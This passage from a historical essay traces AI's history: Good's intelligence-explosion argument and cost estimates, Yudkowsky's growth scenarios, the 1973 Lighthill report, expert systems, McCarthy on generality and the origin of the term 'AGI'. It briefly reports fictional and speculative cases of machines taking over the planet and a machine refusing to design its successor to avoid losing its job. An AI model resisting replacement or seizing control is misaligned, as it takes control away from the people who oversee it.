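| Each gain is 10 points | 110 | 150 | 200 | Steady growth without limit |
| Each gain is 10 per cent | 110 | 161 | 259 | Growth in ever larger steps |

Every machine in the table designs a better one, as step 3 requires. But under the top rule, later machines are never much better than the second generation, so the improvement doesn't amount to an explosion.

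The table also leaves out time. If each design takes a year, the tenth successor is ready after ten years. If the first design takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, because the easy improvements come first, the tenth successor is ready after 1,023 years. If each later design instead takes half as long as the one before, the tenth successor is ready in just under two years.

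Ray Solomonoff, who had spent the whole summer of 1956 at Dartmouth, made an argument based only on computing speed in a 1985 article. He supposed that computers double in speed every two years while their designers think at human speed. Once the designers are programs running on the newest computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so the infinite series of doublings fits into four years. Physical limits would end the doublings early, and someone would still have to build the chip factories. The argument could hold even if no machine produced better ideas than its predecessor.

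Good's argument needs an assumption that his definition does not guarantee. Chalmers called it the "proportionality thesis", as quoted in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). It holds that a given increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. If we measure increases in per cent, the bottom row of the table satisfies the thesis. The top row does not, because a machine there that is 10 per cent better than its parent designs a successor only about 4.5 per cent better than itself.

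Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks how much further improvement a machine gets from reinvesting an improvement it has already made. He illustrates the question with an atomic pile, as Turing had in 1950, but warns that he is not arguing by analogy. The pile's behaviour depends on *k*, the average number of neutrons that each neutron goes on to produce. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

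In the first self-sustaining man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. It grew so slowly because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons emerge late, and the reaction could not grow without them. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge almost immediately, had given the same *k* on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. So someone who knows that the return is slightly above 1 can't predict the speed of growth without also knowing how long each cycle takes.

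Yudkowsky sets out three possibilities for machine intelligence:

- **Fizzle.** On many problems, performance rises only with the logarithm of the work. A machine that puts a million units of work into improving itself might then gain six units, and reinvesting those six would raise the total to about 6.000003.
- **Combustion.** The world economy has long grown roughly exponentially because people reinvest what they gain. AI would speed this up gradually, since any one machine would contribute only a small part of the progress in computing.
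- **Explosion.** People have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in larger or faster brains, but a machine could buy more hardware or rewrite its own programs. Its growth would then be much steeper than anything in human history.

Yudkowsky leans towards expecting an explosion, partly because evolution did not need ever longer periods to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and then to *Homo sapiens*, though he calls his own short version of this argument "incredibly oversimplified". This evidence also concerns natural selection acting on brains, and engineers may run out of easy improvements sooner or later than evolution did. The argument for combustion is weakened by extrapolating from a period in which the researchers' brains stayed the same. Companies have begun to publish measurements of how much AI research AI systems can do, which are more direct evidence than either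 argument uses. Good had no such measurements in 1965, and his word "unquestionably" was far too strong.

### Docile enough

Writers often omit the proviso in step 5. Yudkowsky's quotation of the paragraph stops just before it, which makes Good's conditional claim look like a promise that nobody will ever need to invent anything again. Good also said it was uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative, because the human race might become redundant.

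Good's condition that the machine tell people how to keep it under control is still odd, because they could trust its answer only if it were already docile. His 1959 remark that the important thing was to give machines the aim of serving human beings makes more sense, because that work would be done before the intelligence explosion. He did not explain how to do it on either occasion.

Good gave more thought to the possibility that a machine might refuse to take part in the intelligence explosion. In a science fiction story he had read, a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could improve itself by acquiring new equipment until it was unrecognizable. In 1962 he also argued that there should eventually be only one ultraintelligent machine, under the control of the United Nations, since several might come into conflict.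 If the Americans and the Russians each built one, he supposed that the two machines would meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to join together. He called this a possible route to world government.

The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge thought that Good had avoided the most disturbing consequence. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) argued that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. The comparison is not quite fair to Good, because rabbits had no say in designing people. Good left open whether the machine's designers could use that advantage.

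### A neural net with radio links

Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural net. By his count, the human cortex has about five billion neurons, and a large part of it works at the same time, whereas the computers of the day did one thing at a time. He expected electronic parts to be perhaps a million times faster than neurons, but he still thought the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel" to match the brain, above all at recalling facts. He was not certain of this, because neurons are unreliable and some of the brain's activity may only compensate for their failures. A machine with reliable parts could do without that activity.

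To connect so many units, Good suggested giving many of them a tiny radio transmitter and receiver. Two units would be connected if they used nearly the same frequency, and the closer the tuning, the stronger the connection. The net would learn through random changes in the strength of its connections. Each time a connection helped to activate or inhibit a unit, it would have a small chance of becoming one step stronger. If it went unused for a certain time, it would have a small chance of becoming one step weaker. With a chance of one in a hundred, for example, a connection would need about a hundred successes to gain a step. Good kept the chances small because otherwise the strengths would change too quickly for the machine to be useful.

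Good took his theory of what such a net would do from Donald Hebb, whose work Rochester had also tried to simulate. In Hebb's theory, an idea corresponds to a "cell assembly", a group of neurons that have come to fire together. Good added smaller groups, or subassemblies, that different assemblies can share and that stay active for a while after the assembly stops firing. He proposed that the meaning of a sentence physically consists of the subassemblies it leaves active.

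Good thought that brains store meanings because it is efficient. If people can express each idea in a hundred wordings, a memory that stored every wording separately would need 100 × 100 = 10,000 links to record that two ideas go together, while a memory that stored only meanings would need one.

An instructor would teach the machine like a child, by rewarding it, punishing it and talking to it. Good expected this to be easier if the machine were somewhat like a robot, because a robot's actions are concrete. An ordinary computer attached to the machine's neural net would handle the more formal operations. The plan resembles Turing's child machine, with a neural net for a brain, and also relies on a teacher. The neural net makes the plan closer to the AI of the 2020s than anything in the Dartmouth proposal is.

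Good's design was inspired by the brain. He wrote that people would probably construct the machine in their own image, but that analogy with the brain would only "partly" suggest the design. He did not guess at the principles of later machines, since ultraintelligent machines would design those.

### Ten dollars a neuron

Good also thought that, at ten dollars for each artificial neuron, a hundred billion dollars might be enough to simulate all the neurons of a brain, and indeed of a whole man. That implies ten billion neurons, his 1959 figure for the brain. The modern count, which Muehlhauser gives in a correction to Shannon, is 86 billion, which would cost $860 billion at Good's price. Good was again not proposing to scan anybody's brain, and his price covers the artificial neurons but not the work of finding out how to connect them.

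Good estimated the machine's value to judge whether so much money would be well spent. A writer named Carter had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good called this amount a keynes and suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a megakeynes, or a million times as much, because it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He doubted that anyone would put up more than a millikeynes, or £100 million. At the exchange rate of the time, that was about $280 million, enough for 28 million of his ten-dollar neurons, or roughly 0.3 per cent of the number he thought the brain contained.

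The chance of success that would justify spending a millikeynes is easy to calculate:

0.001 keynes ÷ 1,000,000 keynes = 0.000000001, or one in a billion

An online transcription of the paper prints Good's figure as "108", followed by a note to check the superscript. If he wrote 10^-8, his threshold was ten times higher than the calculation gives. Both figures are so small that the difference hardly matters. A more serious problem is that the calculation includes only the good outcome. If a bad outcome would do as much harm as a good one would do good, a project with equal chances of each does not justify any spending. If, as Good thought, it was uncertain whether the outcome would be good or bad, a one-in-a-billion chance of success does not justify the expense unless the chance of disaster is smaller still.

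In August 1962, the British scientist B. V. Bowden said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that at double the cost, the machine would be ultraintelligent.

In 1962 Good had described a similar progression that started with less capable machines. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine as capable as a human baby would then cost many times more, but one equal to a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

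Newton's example supports Good's argument, since his brain presumably needed no more food or space than his neighbours' did. Good's figures for animals support it less. He reported that some whales have about three times as many neurons as people, and joked that they might be ultraintelligent. In 1959 he had noted that chimpanzees have almost as many as people. If these figures are right, the number of neurons explains rather little of the difference in intelligence between species, yet more neurons are what the extra money would buy. The doubling of cost was a guess that assumed the design was already right.

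### Four forecasts

Good gave four different forecasts between 1959 and 1970, and Muehlhauser has collected them from the originals.

| Year | What Good expected | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1959 | A really useful artificial brain | In about 20 years, with a range of roughly 13 to 30 |
| 1962 | Machines that set off an explosive development in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probably than not within the twentieth century |
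| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

Good's forecasts in the table are for slightly different events, so they aren't revisions of a single forecast. Still, in the eight years from 1962 to 1970, his predicted date moved sixteen years later. No machine met his definition by 2004, the end of his last range. In 1962 he had offered his date "for what it is worth" and warned that his expectations might be wrong.

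In the 1959 lecture, Good contrasted the great number of neurons in the brain with the speed and falling cost of electronics. He also pointed out that evolution is wasteful and blind, while engineers can choose intelligently what to keep. These are general reasons to think that people could build an artificial brain faster than evolution built the natural one, but they don't show whether it would take twenty years or a hundred. His cost estimates were also imprecise. He gave $100 million in 1959 and, in 1962, a figure that Muehlhauser reports as 10^(8.7 ± 1) dollars, or about $50 million to $5 billion.

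### Self-improvement in 1955 and in 1965

Definitions in Good's 1959 lecture help to distinguish his argument from the Dartmouth proposal, which had also mentioned machines that improve themselves. Good said that something with an aim and a procedure for pursuing it learns if it changes the procedure, based on experience, in ways that tend to improve it. The method it uses to make those changes is a procedure of type II, and "learning of type II" means improving that method too. One could continue to type III and beyond.

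A draughts program that adjusts how it values pieces after each game learns in the ordinary sense. If it also identifies which kinds of adjustment work and changes its method accordingly, it has learned at the second level. The proposal's few lines on self-improvement cover both, and perhaps more, but not a machine that designs its successor.

Good's intelligence explosion does not strictly need self-improvement, because one machine could design a better one without changing itself. He introduced self-improvement to deal with the case of a machine that feared being replaced. The Dartmouth proposal's fifth problem, self-improvement, is therefore a possible ingredient of an intelligence explosion but not an early statement of the idea.

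### Seldom outside science fiction

After setting out the argument in 1965, Good remarked that it was curious that the point was so seldom made outside science fiction. He was well placed to judge, since he had lectured at IBM and spoken at an engineers' session on artificial intelligence in January 1963, and his references include Minsky, Samuel, Selfridge and Rosenblatt. The only three works he cited as examples of writing on the intelligence explosion were his own. At the engineers' meetings he had heard a speaker make much the same remark as Bowden, and he took this as proof that highly intelligent people could overlook the explosion.

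This is good evidence that an intelligence explosion was not among the field's stated aims. However, Shannon's 1963 article introduced a machine takeover as a problem "often discussed", though it dismissed the problem as distant. People were apparently familiar with the idea that machines might become cleverer than them and take over, but not with Good's account of how this might happen.

Minsky came close to Good's argument in 1966. In a passage that *The Mind of the Machine* quotes, he wrote that it was unreasonable to think that machines could become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop". He added that the presence of intellectually superior beings would utterly change what people do and hope for, whether or not people kept some control. Minsky, one of the four Dartmouth proposers, had only called superhuman machines possible in 1961. By 1966 he expected them as a consequence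 of success, and he doubted whether people would want to control them.

Novelists explored the subject in more detail. Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline includes D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), in which the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers and one of them improves itself until it can take over the planet. Good had imagined the American and Russian machines four years earlier, but with a better outcome. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) suggested that somebody should start an association to deal with the dangers of ultraintelligent machines.

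## The Lighthill report of 1973 and the narrowing of aims

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council, the main source of money for university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research. Donald Michie's group at Edinburgh, the most important in the country, also wanted an American computer, the DEC-10. The council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluid flow, to review the field. Lighthill, who had never worked on AI, agreed to spend two months reading and asking questions and then report how the field looked to an outsider. *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and the four replies that the council published with it.

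People mostly remember the report for its effect on funding, but it is also good evidence of what AI researchers wanted, because Lighthill sorted their projects by purpose. He called a general-purpose program that solves problems as people do "the coveted long-term goal of AI activity" and thought it was as remote as ever.

Lighthill was not a neutral judge. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's private papers to show that the council had steered him before he began. Agar also argues that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems. Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, writing that the council commissioned the report to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory. The Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025) mentions the council's worries about cost. These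 accounts don't make Lighthill's arguments wrong, but the council probably expected his conclusion.

### Automation, brains and a bridge

Lighthill divided AI into three categories.

| Category | Purpose | Examples | Lighthill's verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: advanced automation | To replace people in particular jobs | Reading print, translating, assembling products | Respectable results, but fewer than researchers had hoped |
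| B: building robots | To mimic human abilities, and so form a bridge between A and C | Chess programs, block-stacking programs, machines with a camera and an arm | Failure |
| C: computer-based study of the central nervous system | To test theories of the brain and mind | Models of the cerebellum, of vision and of memory | Useful, mainly to psychology, but again disappointing |

Lighthill used "robot" to mean any device or program that mimics human abilities without doing a useful job. The term therefore covered a chess program but not a factory machine that packed parcels. Michie had drawn a similar map of the field in 1964, with automation and brain research as the two ends of a dumbbell and a question mark on the bar between them. Agar concludes that Lighthill must have taken his map from Michie's, directly or indirectly.

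Lighthill compared automation research with what ordinary engineers had achieved in the same years. An automatic landing system built with conventional methods, for example, had satisfied regulators who demanded a failure rate below one in ten million. AI programs did well only when their programmers put in a great deal of detailed knowledge. His best example was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. He thought that in brain research, computer models had helped psychologists rule out theories that could not be made to work.

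Lighthill thought robot building was worthwhile only for what it contributed to the other two categories, and he found it contributed little. Machines needed large amounts of computer time to tell everyday objects apart, and engineers were struggling to match the eye-limb coordination that an octopus can learn. He praised one recent success, Terry Winograd's program for conversing in English about blocks on a table, but doubted that its methods would work in a less restricted setting.

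Lighthill also reported letters from "able and respected scientists" who thought that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a person, and that machine intelligence might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He didn't name them, though I. J. Good is on his list of sources. He quoted the letters to show how wild the predictions were, so they may not be typical. Still, at least a few researchers in 1972 were willing to tell a government adviser that machines might surpass human intelligence.

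### Why search trees grow so fast

Lighthill gave one general reason for the disappointments, the combinatorial explosion. A program often has to combine the facts it stores, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of facts. A hundred facts can form 161,700 groups of three, while a thousand can form about 166 million.

The same thing happens when a program looks ahead. If there are *n* choices at each step, there are *n*^*r* possible sequences of *r* steps. Suppose that a chess player always has 30 legal moves and that a computer examines a million positions a second:

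| Moves ahead, counting both players | Final positions | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 900 | About a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 810,000 | 0.8 seconds |
| 6 | 729 million | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 656 billion | 7.6 days |
| 10 | 590 trillion | 19 years |

A computer a thousand times faster could search only two moves further ahead in the same time. Lighthill was thinking of this when he wrote that the combinatorial explosion rapidly cancels out any gain in computer power.

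Heuristics, the rules of thumb that Newell and Simon had relied on, make the tree smaller. If a rule picks out the five most promising moves at each turn, looking ten moves ahead takes about ten seconds instead of 19 years, although the program may discard the best move. Lighthill objected that the rule comes from people who already know the game. In computer chess, he wrote, "the intelligence contribution is human", and the machine adds speed and reliability. People would have to supply new knowledge for each new subject, so success at chess or chemistry did not bring a general program any closer.

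This is Lighthill's best argument, and the responses answered only part of it. John McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* (1974) criticized Lighthill for treating the explosion as a recent discovery. AI researchers had known about it from the beginning, as the Dartmouth proposal's warning against exhaustive search confirms. Michie listed methods that are not tied to one subject, including alpha-beta pruning. With this method, once a program has found one good reply to a move, it can reject the move without examining the other replies. If the program tries the best moves first, it can look ten moves ahead in our example by examining about 49 million final positions, which takes 49 seconds, and it reaches the same decision as a full search. But guessing which moves to try first takes some knowledge of chess, and the tree still grows exponentially.

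The psychologist Stuart Sutherland, who wrote the longest of the four published replies, admitted that nobody knew how to make a program invent its own heuristics. But he also pointed out that nobody could yet know how far heuristics would go, and called Lighthill's pessimism almost an act of faith. That seems right, because the combinatorial explosion rules out blind search, but it can't rule out intelligence, since people manage without blind search. Lighthill also underestimated learning. He thought handwriting recognition was "completely out of reach", and that machines could learn to recognise speech only if the vocabulary was tiny. Programs trained on large numbers of examples later recognised both handwriting and speech with large vocabularies.

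### A subject of its own

McCarthy mainly objected that the three categories left out what AI researchers mostly did, or should have been doing. He described this work as studying the structure of information and of problem solving, independently of applications and of how animals or people solve problems. He argued that the way to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver. Chess seems to require looking ahead "whether the apparatus is made of neurons or transistors", and any solver has to pick out the relevant information and divide a large problem into smaller ones.

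Michie's reply made a similar point by comparing AI to aerodynamics, the science on which both aircraft engineers and biologists who study birds depend. He argued that robots and chess programs, like wind tunnels, were equipment for testing theories, and that Lighthill had mistaken the equipment for the science. Michie called the science "Intelligence Theory" and admitted that it was at a primitive stage. Sutherland proposed that the letter B stand for "basic" research.

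Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, mostly agreed with Lighthill. He doubted that there were many general principles to find, and joked that between studying people and building useful machines there was room for making machines do "complicated and useless things". The dispute was partly about whether such principles existed, and too few were known in 1973 to settle it. Michie's list included some theorems about search and several methods of learning, but no theory comparable to aerodynamics.

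McCarthy argued that general AI doesn't need the brain as its model. He cited a result from Minsky's 1954 thesis, that almost any proposed model of a neuron can serve as a part for a universal computer. Knowing how a neuron works therefore doesn't narrow down what a machine made of neurons could think. McCarthy also dismissed Donald Hebb's cell assemblies, the basis of Rochester's simulations and Good's ultraintelligent machine. He wrote that twenty years of programming had made it implausible that the assemblies would learn much without some additional organisation.

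Lighthill leaned towards the opposite view. He thought the brain used specialised hardware very economically, and that clever software might never reproduce the brain's ability to organise itself. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked on theoretical psychology at Edinburgh, took a position between the two. He thought AI was valuable mainly for what it could teach people about human thought, but he expected more from programs that expressed theories of thinking than from models of the brain's circuits. He suggested the name "cognitive science" for the whole subject.

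McCarthy's argument shows that copying the brain is unnecessary in principle, but not that ignoring it is the quickest way to succeed. His own example is also weaker than it looks. Deep Blue and a human grandmaster both look ahead, but the machine examined vastly more positions, so the problem can be approached in quite different ways. Sutherland gave a better example of what an engineer can leave out. People can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, a limit that a psychologist's model has to reproduce but an engineer building an intelligent machine can ignore.

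### Who cut the money, and when

Lighthill made no costed recommendations but predicted that robot building would lose prestige and then money. An overview published with the symposium describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders, which lasted almost a decade. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government ended support at all but two universities. McCarthy and Michie argued with Lighthill in a televised debate in June 1973, and American researchers wrote to Flowers in protest.

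The report was probably not the only cause of the decline. Sutherland, who wanted more money for basic AI, had written in 1972 that much of the British work was seven years behind the Americans and that spending a million pounds on it at once would not be worthwhile. Michie rejected this. In 1982 Needham, who had sided with Lighthill, co-wrote a review that recommended strengthening Edinburgh. Lighthill replied that his report had helped AI there to flourish, with Michie playing little part.

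Accounts of the United States differ more. Most of the money there came from the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, later DARPA. Some writers date the start of the first "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest, to about 1973 and attribute it to both Lighthill's report and a law that required military research to have military uses. Haigh dates this law to 1973, but the best-known version, the Mansfield Amendment, dates from 1969. In the chapter *Understanding Queries and Signals*, Nilsson (2013) explains that the agency's managers softened the amendment's effect until about the mid-1970s by describing their research in terms of applications. In *Boomtimes*, another chapter of the same history, Nilsson (2013) says the promise of applications kept up overall funding, and he calls the decade from 1975 a boom.

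Haigh denies that there was a general AI winter in the 1970s. Membership of the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. This is good evidence that interest was growing, but it doesn't show how much money the leading laboratories received or what they had to promise in return. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes a gradual move from open-ended research at a few centres to applied work with military uses. So the field could grow while it became harder to get funding for work on general intelligence.

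### Expert systems

Among the applications, expert systems attracted most of the excitement. These programs imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. Their builders typically interviewed specialists and wrote down the specialists' knowledge as rules. One rule might be that an order for a computer with a disc drive also needs a controller, and another that a controller needs a free slot in the cabinet. The program applies every rule that fits the case, adds the conclusions to the facts of the case, and repeats this until no more rules apply. It can do the job well without any information about other subjects.

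R1, a program that helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' orders, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser concluded that this enthusiasm was mostly about specialised commercial products, not human-level AI. A 1982 article in *Fortune* opened with talk of "genuine intelligence" but was mostly about how hard it was to get even simple programs to work. He knows of only three forecasts of human-level AI published by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by David Waltz. All three extrapolated computer power instead of relying on expert systems.

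Nilsson also wrote in a 1995 article that AI shifted in the 1970s from general problem solvers to expert programs, partly because general systems were hard to build. The funders' demand for applications encouraged this shift but can't have started it, because Lighthill already saw DENDRAL as a model of success in 1972. In a 1986 interview Lighthill said that AI had developed much as he had forecast, and he had a point about the value of specialised knowledge.

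Researchers who remembered the 1960s were uneasy. At a panel discussion in 1984, Drew McDermott warned that expectations were too high and that the field had to discipline itself to avoid an "AI Winter". The market for expert systems collapsed a few years later, and Haigh considers that collapse the real AI winter.

### Five to 500 years

McCarthy did not give up the general goal. In his reply to Lighthill, he mentioned a £250 bet that chess programs would improve enough by 1978, which he later lost, but he saw no way to set a deadline for solving the remaining problems. In 1963, by contrast, he had set a ten-year goal, according to Moravec.

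His 1977 estimate of five to 500 years covers any time between 1982 and 2477, which is too wide to be useful as a timetable, though it implies that he expected success. In 1978 he gave the same range for domestic robots, a narrower goal that writers sometimes confuse with human-level AI. His joke about needing the Einsteins first reflected his view that progress depended on conceptual breakthroughs and that a large engineering effort would be premature.

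McCarthy had also asked colleagues who invented general schemes for intelligence, such as the General Problem Solver, to express their hopes more cautiously. He expected people to keep inventing such schemes and thought that "most likely, one of them will eventually prove adequate".

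## How general intelligence returned as a stated goal

McCarthy had begun asking for more work on generality before Lighthill wrote his report. In August 1971 he drafted a Turing Award lecture, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*. He agreed that programs for chess or theorem proving had been worthwhile, but he also wanted the field to pay attention to a "general artificial intelligence that can tackle any problem doable by a human". He never produced a version of the lecture that he was willing to publish.

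Fifteen years later, the Association for Computing Machinery let McCarthy try again. His *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, published in 1987, is a postscript to the missing lecture. He wrote that the problem of generality was "almost as unsolved as ever".

### Birds with their feet in concrete

McCarthy thought AI programs had never had generality, and that this had been obvious since 1958. He described two symptoms. A small addition to what a program was meant to do often forced its author to rewrite all of it. Also, nobody knew how to build a common-sense database that any program could consult for facts about things like moving objects, families, and buying and selling.

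He illustrated what was missing with MYCIN, an expert system that identified the bacterium making a patient ill. It had many rules about symptoms and laboratory tests, but no way to express the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow in the body. Programs of this type also couldn't have discovered canning. A sealed container is sterile if it has no living bacteria inside. A person can infer from this that heating a sealed tin will sterilise it, however many bacteria it contains, but a rule-based program could apply the definition only by checking the bacteria one at a time.

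He had a similar complaint about the General Problem Solver, which treated every problem as one of turning one expression into another by fixed rules. He thought most problems are not like that. He added that Newell and Simon's predictions of rapid success might have come true if the program had been really general.

McCarthy's remedy was to write facts as sentences of logic, without deciding in advance how they would be used. A program given the fact that colliding objects make a noise can use it to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to infer from silence that two cars didn't collide.

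This ran into two difficulties. The first is that almost every general statement has exceptions. Birds can fly, except for penguins and dead birds, and a critic can always think of another exception. The second, the frame problem, is that the programmer must specify what each action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. Suppose a program covers 10 actions and 20 features of a scene, and each action changes one feature. The programmer then needs 10 × 19 = 190 statements such as "painting a block doesn't move it". A twenty-first feature could require ten more.

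By 1986 logicians had partly answered both by letting the program assume that nothing abnormal is going on unless its facts imply otherwise. But McCarthy admitted that the database still seemed elusive. Whenever he settled on some axioms, he could think of situations where they failed, and he concluded that "there simply isn't a most general context".

McCarthy's diagnosis has held up better than his proposed remedy, logic. Language models can explain both the canning and bird examples, although nobody gave them axioms for either. McCarthy had written that he might be discouraged from pursuing logic if other approaches were having significant success in achieving generality. He also mentioned people who thought knowledge might be stored only as examples, and wished them luck in saying precisely how that would work. Training on examples is roughly what succeeded, though more because of scale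 than because of the kind of precise proposals he was asking for.

### Twenty-two jobs

In *Eye on the Prize* (1995), Nils Nilsson, who had worked on the robot Shakey, wrote that AI's main goal had once been programs with the general problem-solving abilities of humans, but that the field had shifted to expert programs. He thought the field had lost something, but claimed that a second transition was beginning, back towards general competence. The new programs would use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do.

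He expected the transition too soon, since most of the famous successes of the next twenty years were still specialized systems. But he was right about the tools, as language models now use search engines, calculators and other programs for work they can't do well themselves.

Ten years later, in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), Nilsson proposed measuring progress with an "employment test" instead of Turing's imitation game. The score is the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. His sample of 22 jobs from an American employment service, reproduced in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, includes computer programmer, paralegal and geographer, as well as dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide, and marriage and family counsellor. Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs, and replied, "Just what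 do you think human-level AI means?"

The test measures general intelligence only if the same system can learn all the jobs. Otherwise, a company could raise the score by building a separate program for each job, and end up with 22 narrow systems and no general one. Nilsson argued for a single kind of system, with a limited but extensive set of built-in abilities, that people could teach to do any job. This is close to Turing's child machine, except that it would be judged by the jobs it can do instead of by an interrogator.

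### "Real AI"

Neither McCarthy nor Nilsson used the term "artificial general intelligence" in these texts. The earliest known use is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a conference paper about the danger of a new arms race. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, worried mainly about machines that could manufacture weapons, and copies of themselves, from raw materials. He thought advanced AI would increase the danger because it could run the whole process without people.

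His definition fits that concern. METR's *AGI*, a short guide by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, quotes him as defining AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Gubrud added that such systems might be modelled on the brain but did not have to be. He is the first person known to have used the term, and he used it to warn about the technology, not to name a research programme.

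Gubrud's paper had little to do with the later success of the term "AGI". In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities "at the human level and beyond". The working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but liked the other suggestions less. He heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later.

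Goertzel and his colleagues considered "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using at the time. But the term implied that existing systems were weak, which seemed rude to the builders of Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used it for the claim that machines can really have minds. Goertzel saw a problem with "general" too, since no real system can be good at everything.

Springer published the book as *Artificial General Intelligence* in 2007, though Goertzel dates it to 2005. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the term became popular among computer scientists frustrated with the state of their field. There weren't many of them at first. The AGI conference in Oxford in December 2012 and a smaller meeting on the risks of AGI, held alongside it, had 111 participants in total.

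### An old goal with a new name?

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe the 1955 conjecture as a vision of general AI that had shrunk to a "long-term guiding idea" for most researchers, until a small minority took it up again as a technical aim under the label AGI. Their account comes close to the view that AGI is just what the founders called AI, and that the companies pursuing it are therefore finishing the work McCarthy and his colleagues started.

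Nilsson remembered human generality as the field's original main goal. McCarthy's 1971 phrase contains the same three words as Legg's, in a different order, and describes much the same thing. Legg probably hadn't seen McCarthy's unpublished draft, which makes it more telling that both men chose the word "general". The meaning of "AI" had also narrowed. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, dates this change to about 1975 to 1995, when people in areas such as machine learning often avoided calling their work AI. Anyone who still meant what McCarthy had meant therefore needed another term, and Goertzel and Pennachin's use of "Real AI" shows that they thought they were restoring the field's original goal.

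But McCarthy's phrase dates from sixteen years after the Dartmouth proposal, and Nilsson's recollection from forty years after. The proposal included no plan for a single general system and no way to tell whether a system was general. The AGI literature has focused heavily on both problems.

The two goals also differ in the level of ability they require, at least for McCarthy. In *The Logic and Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture from the late 1980s, McCarthy (1989) said that the goal of AI is machines "more capable than humans" at solving problems and achieving goals that require intelligence. He thought this was probably far off. Many definitions of AGI require much less, as little as the performance of an average person. Goertzel and Pennachin's "and beyond" is closer to McCarthy's goal than the definitions that came later.

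The rest of the field had not kept the goal under its old name either, and so many people thought it impossible that reviving it required more than a new name. At a 2006 Dartmouth conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the summer project, the organisers asked the audience when machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence, which is nearly the wording of the conjecture. According to the results Müller and Bostrom obtained, 41 per cent of the 123 people who voted chose "never" and another 41 per cent chose more than 50 years.

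The claim is about right for McCarthy, who had stated a goal much like AGI by 1971 at the latest. It is too strong for the proposal he signed in 1955, which expressed the hope but did not specify the goal.

### Measuring by work

People still disagree about the specification, partly because they measure different things. Nilsson measured work, as OpenAI later did in its charter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) also defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains.

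Paid work has an advantage as a measure of machine intelligence, because the people paying for it already judge its quality. But a definition based on "most" work is ambiguous. In a survey of experts in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked about machines that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They later admitted that they should have said whether this meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. "Most" could also refer to hours worked or wages paid. The total changes too, because jobs that machines take over may lose their value and people invent new ones.

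### Measuring by human abilities

Other definitions list what a human mind can do and test for it, whether or not anyone would pay for the result. Meredith Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind took this approach in *Levels of AGI* (2023). They rate a system on how wide its range is and how well it performs, and leave out physical tasks. For a system with a wide range, there are five levels:

| Level | Performance on a wide range of non-physical tasks |
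| --- | --- |
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult |
| Expert | Better than 90 per cent of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | Better than 99 per cent of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than all of them |

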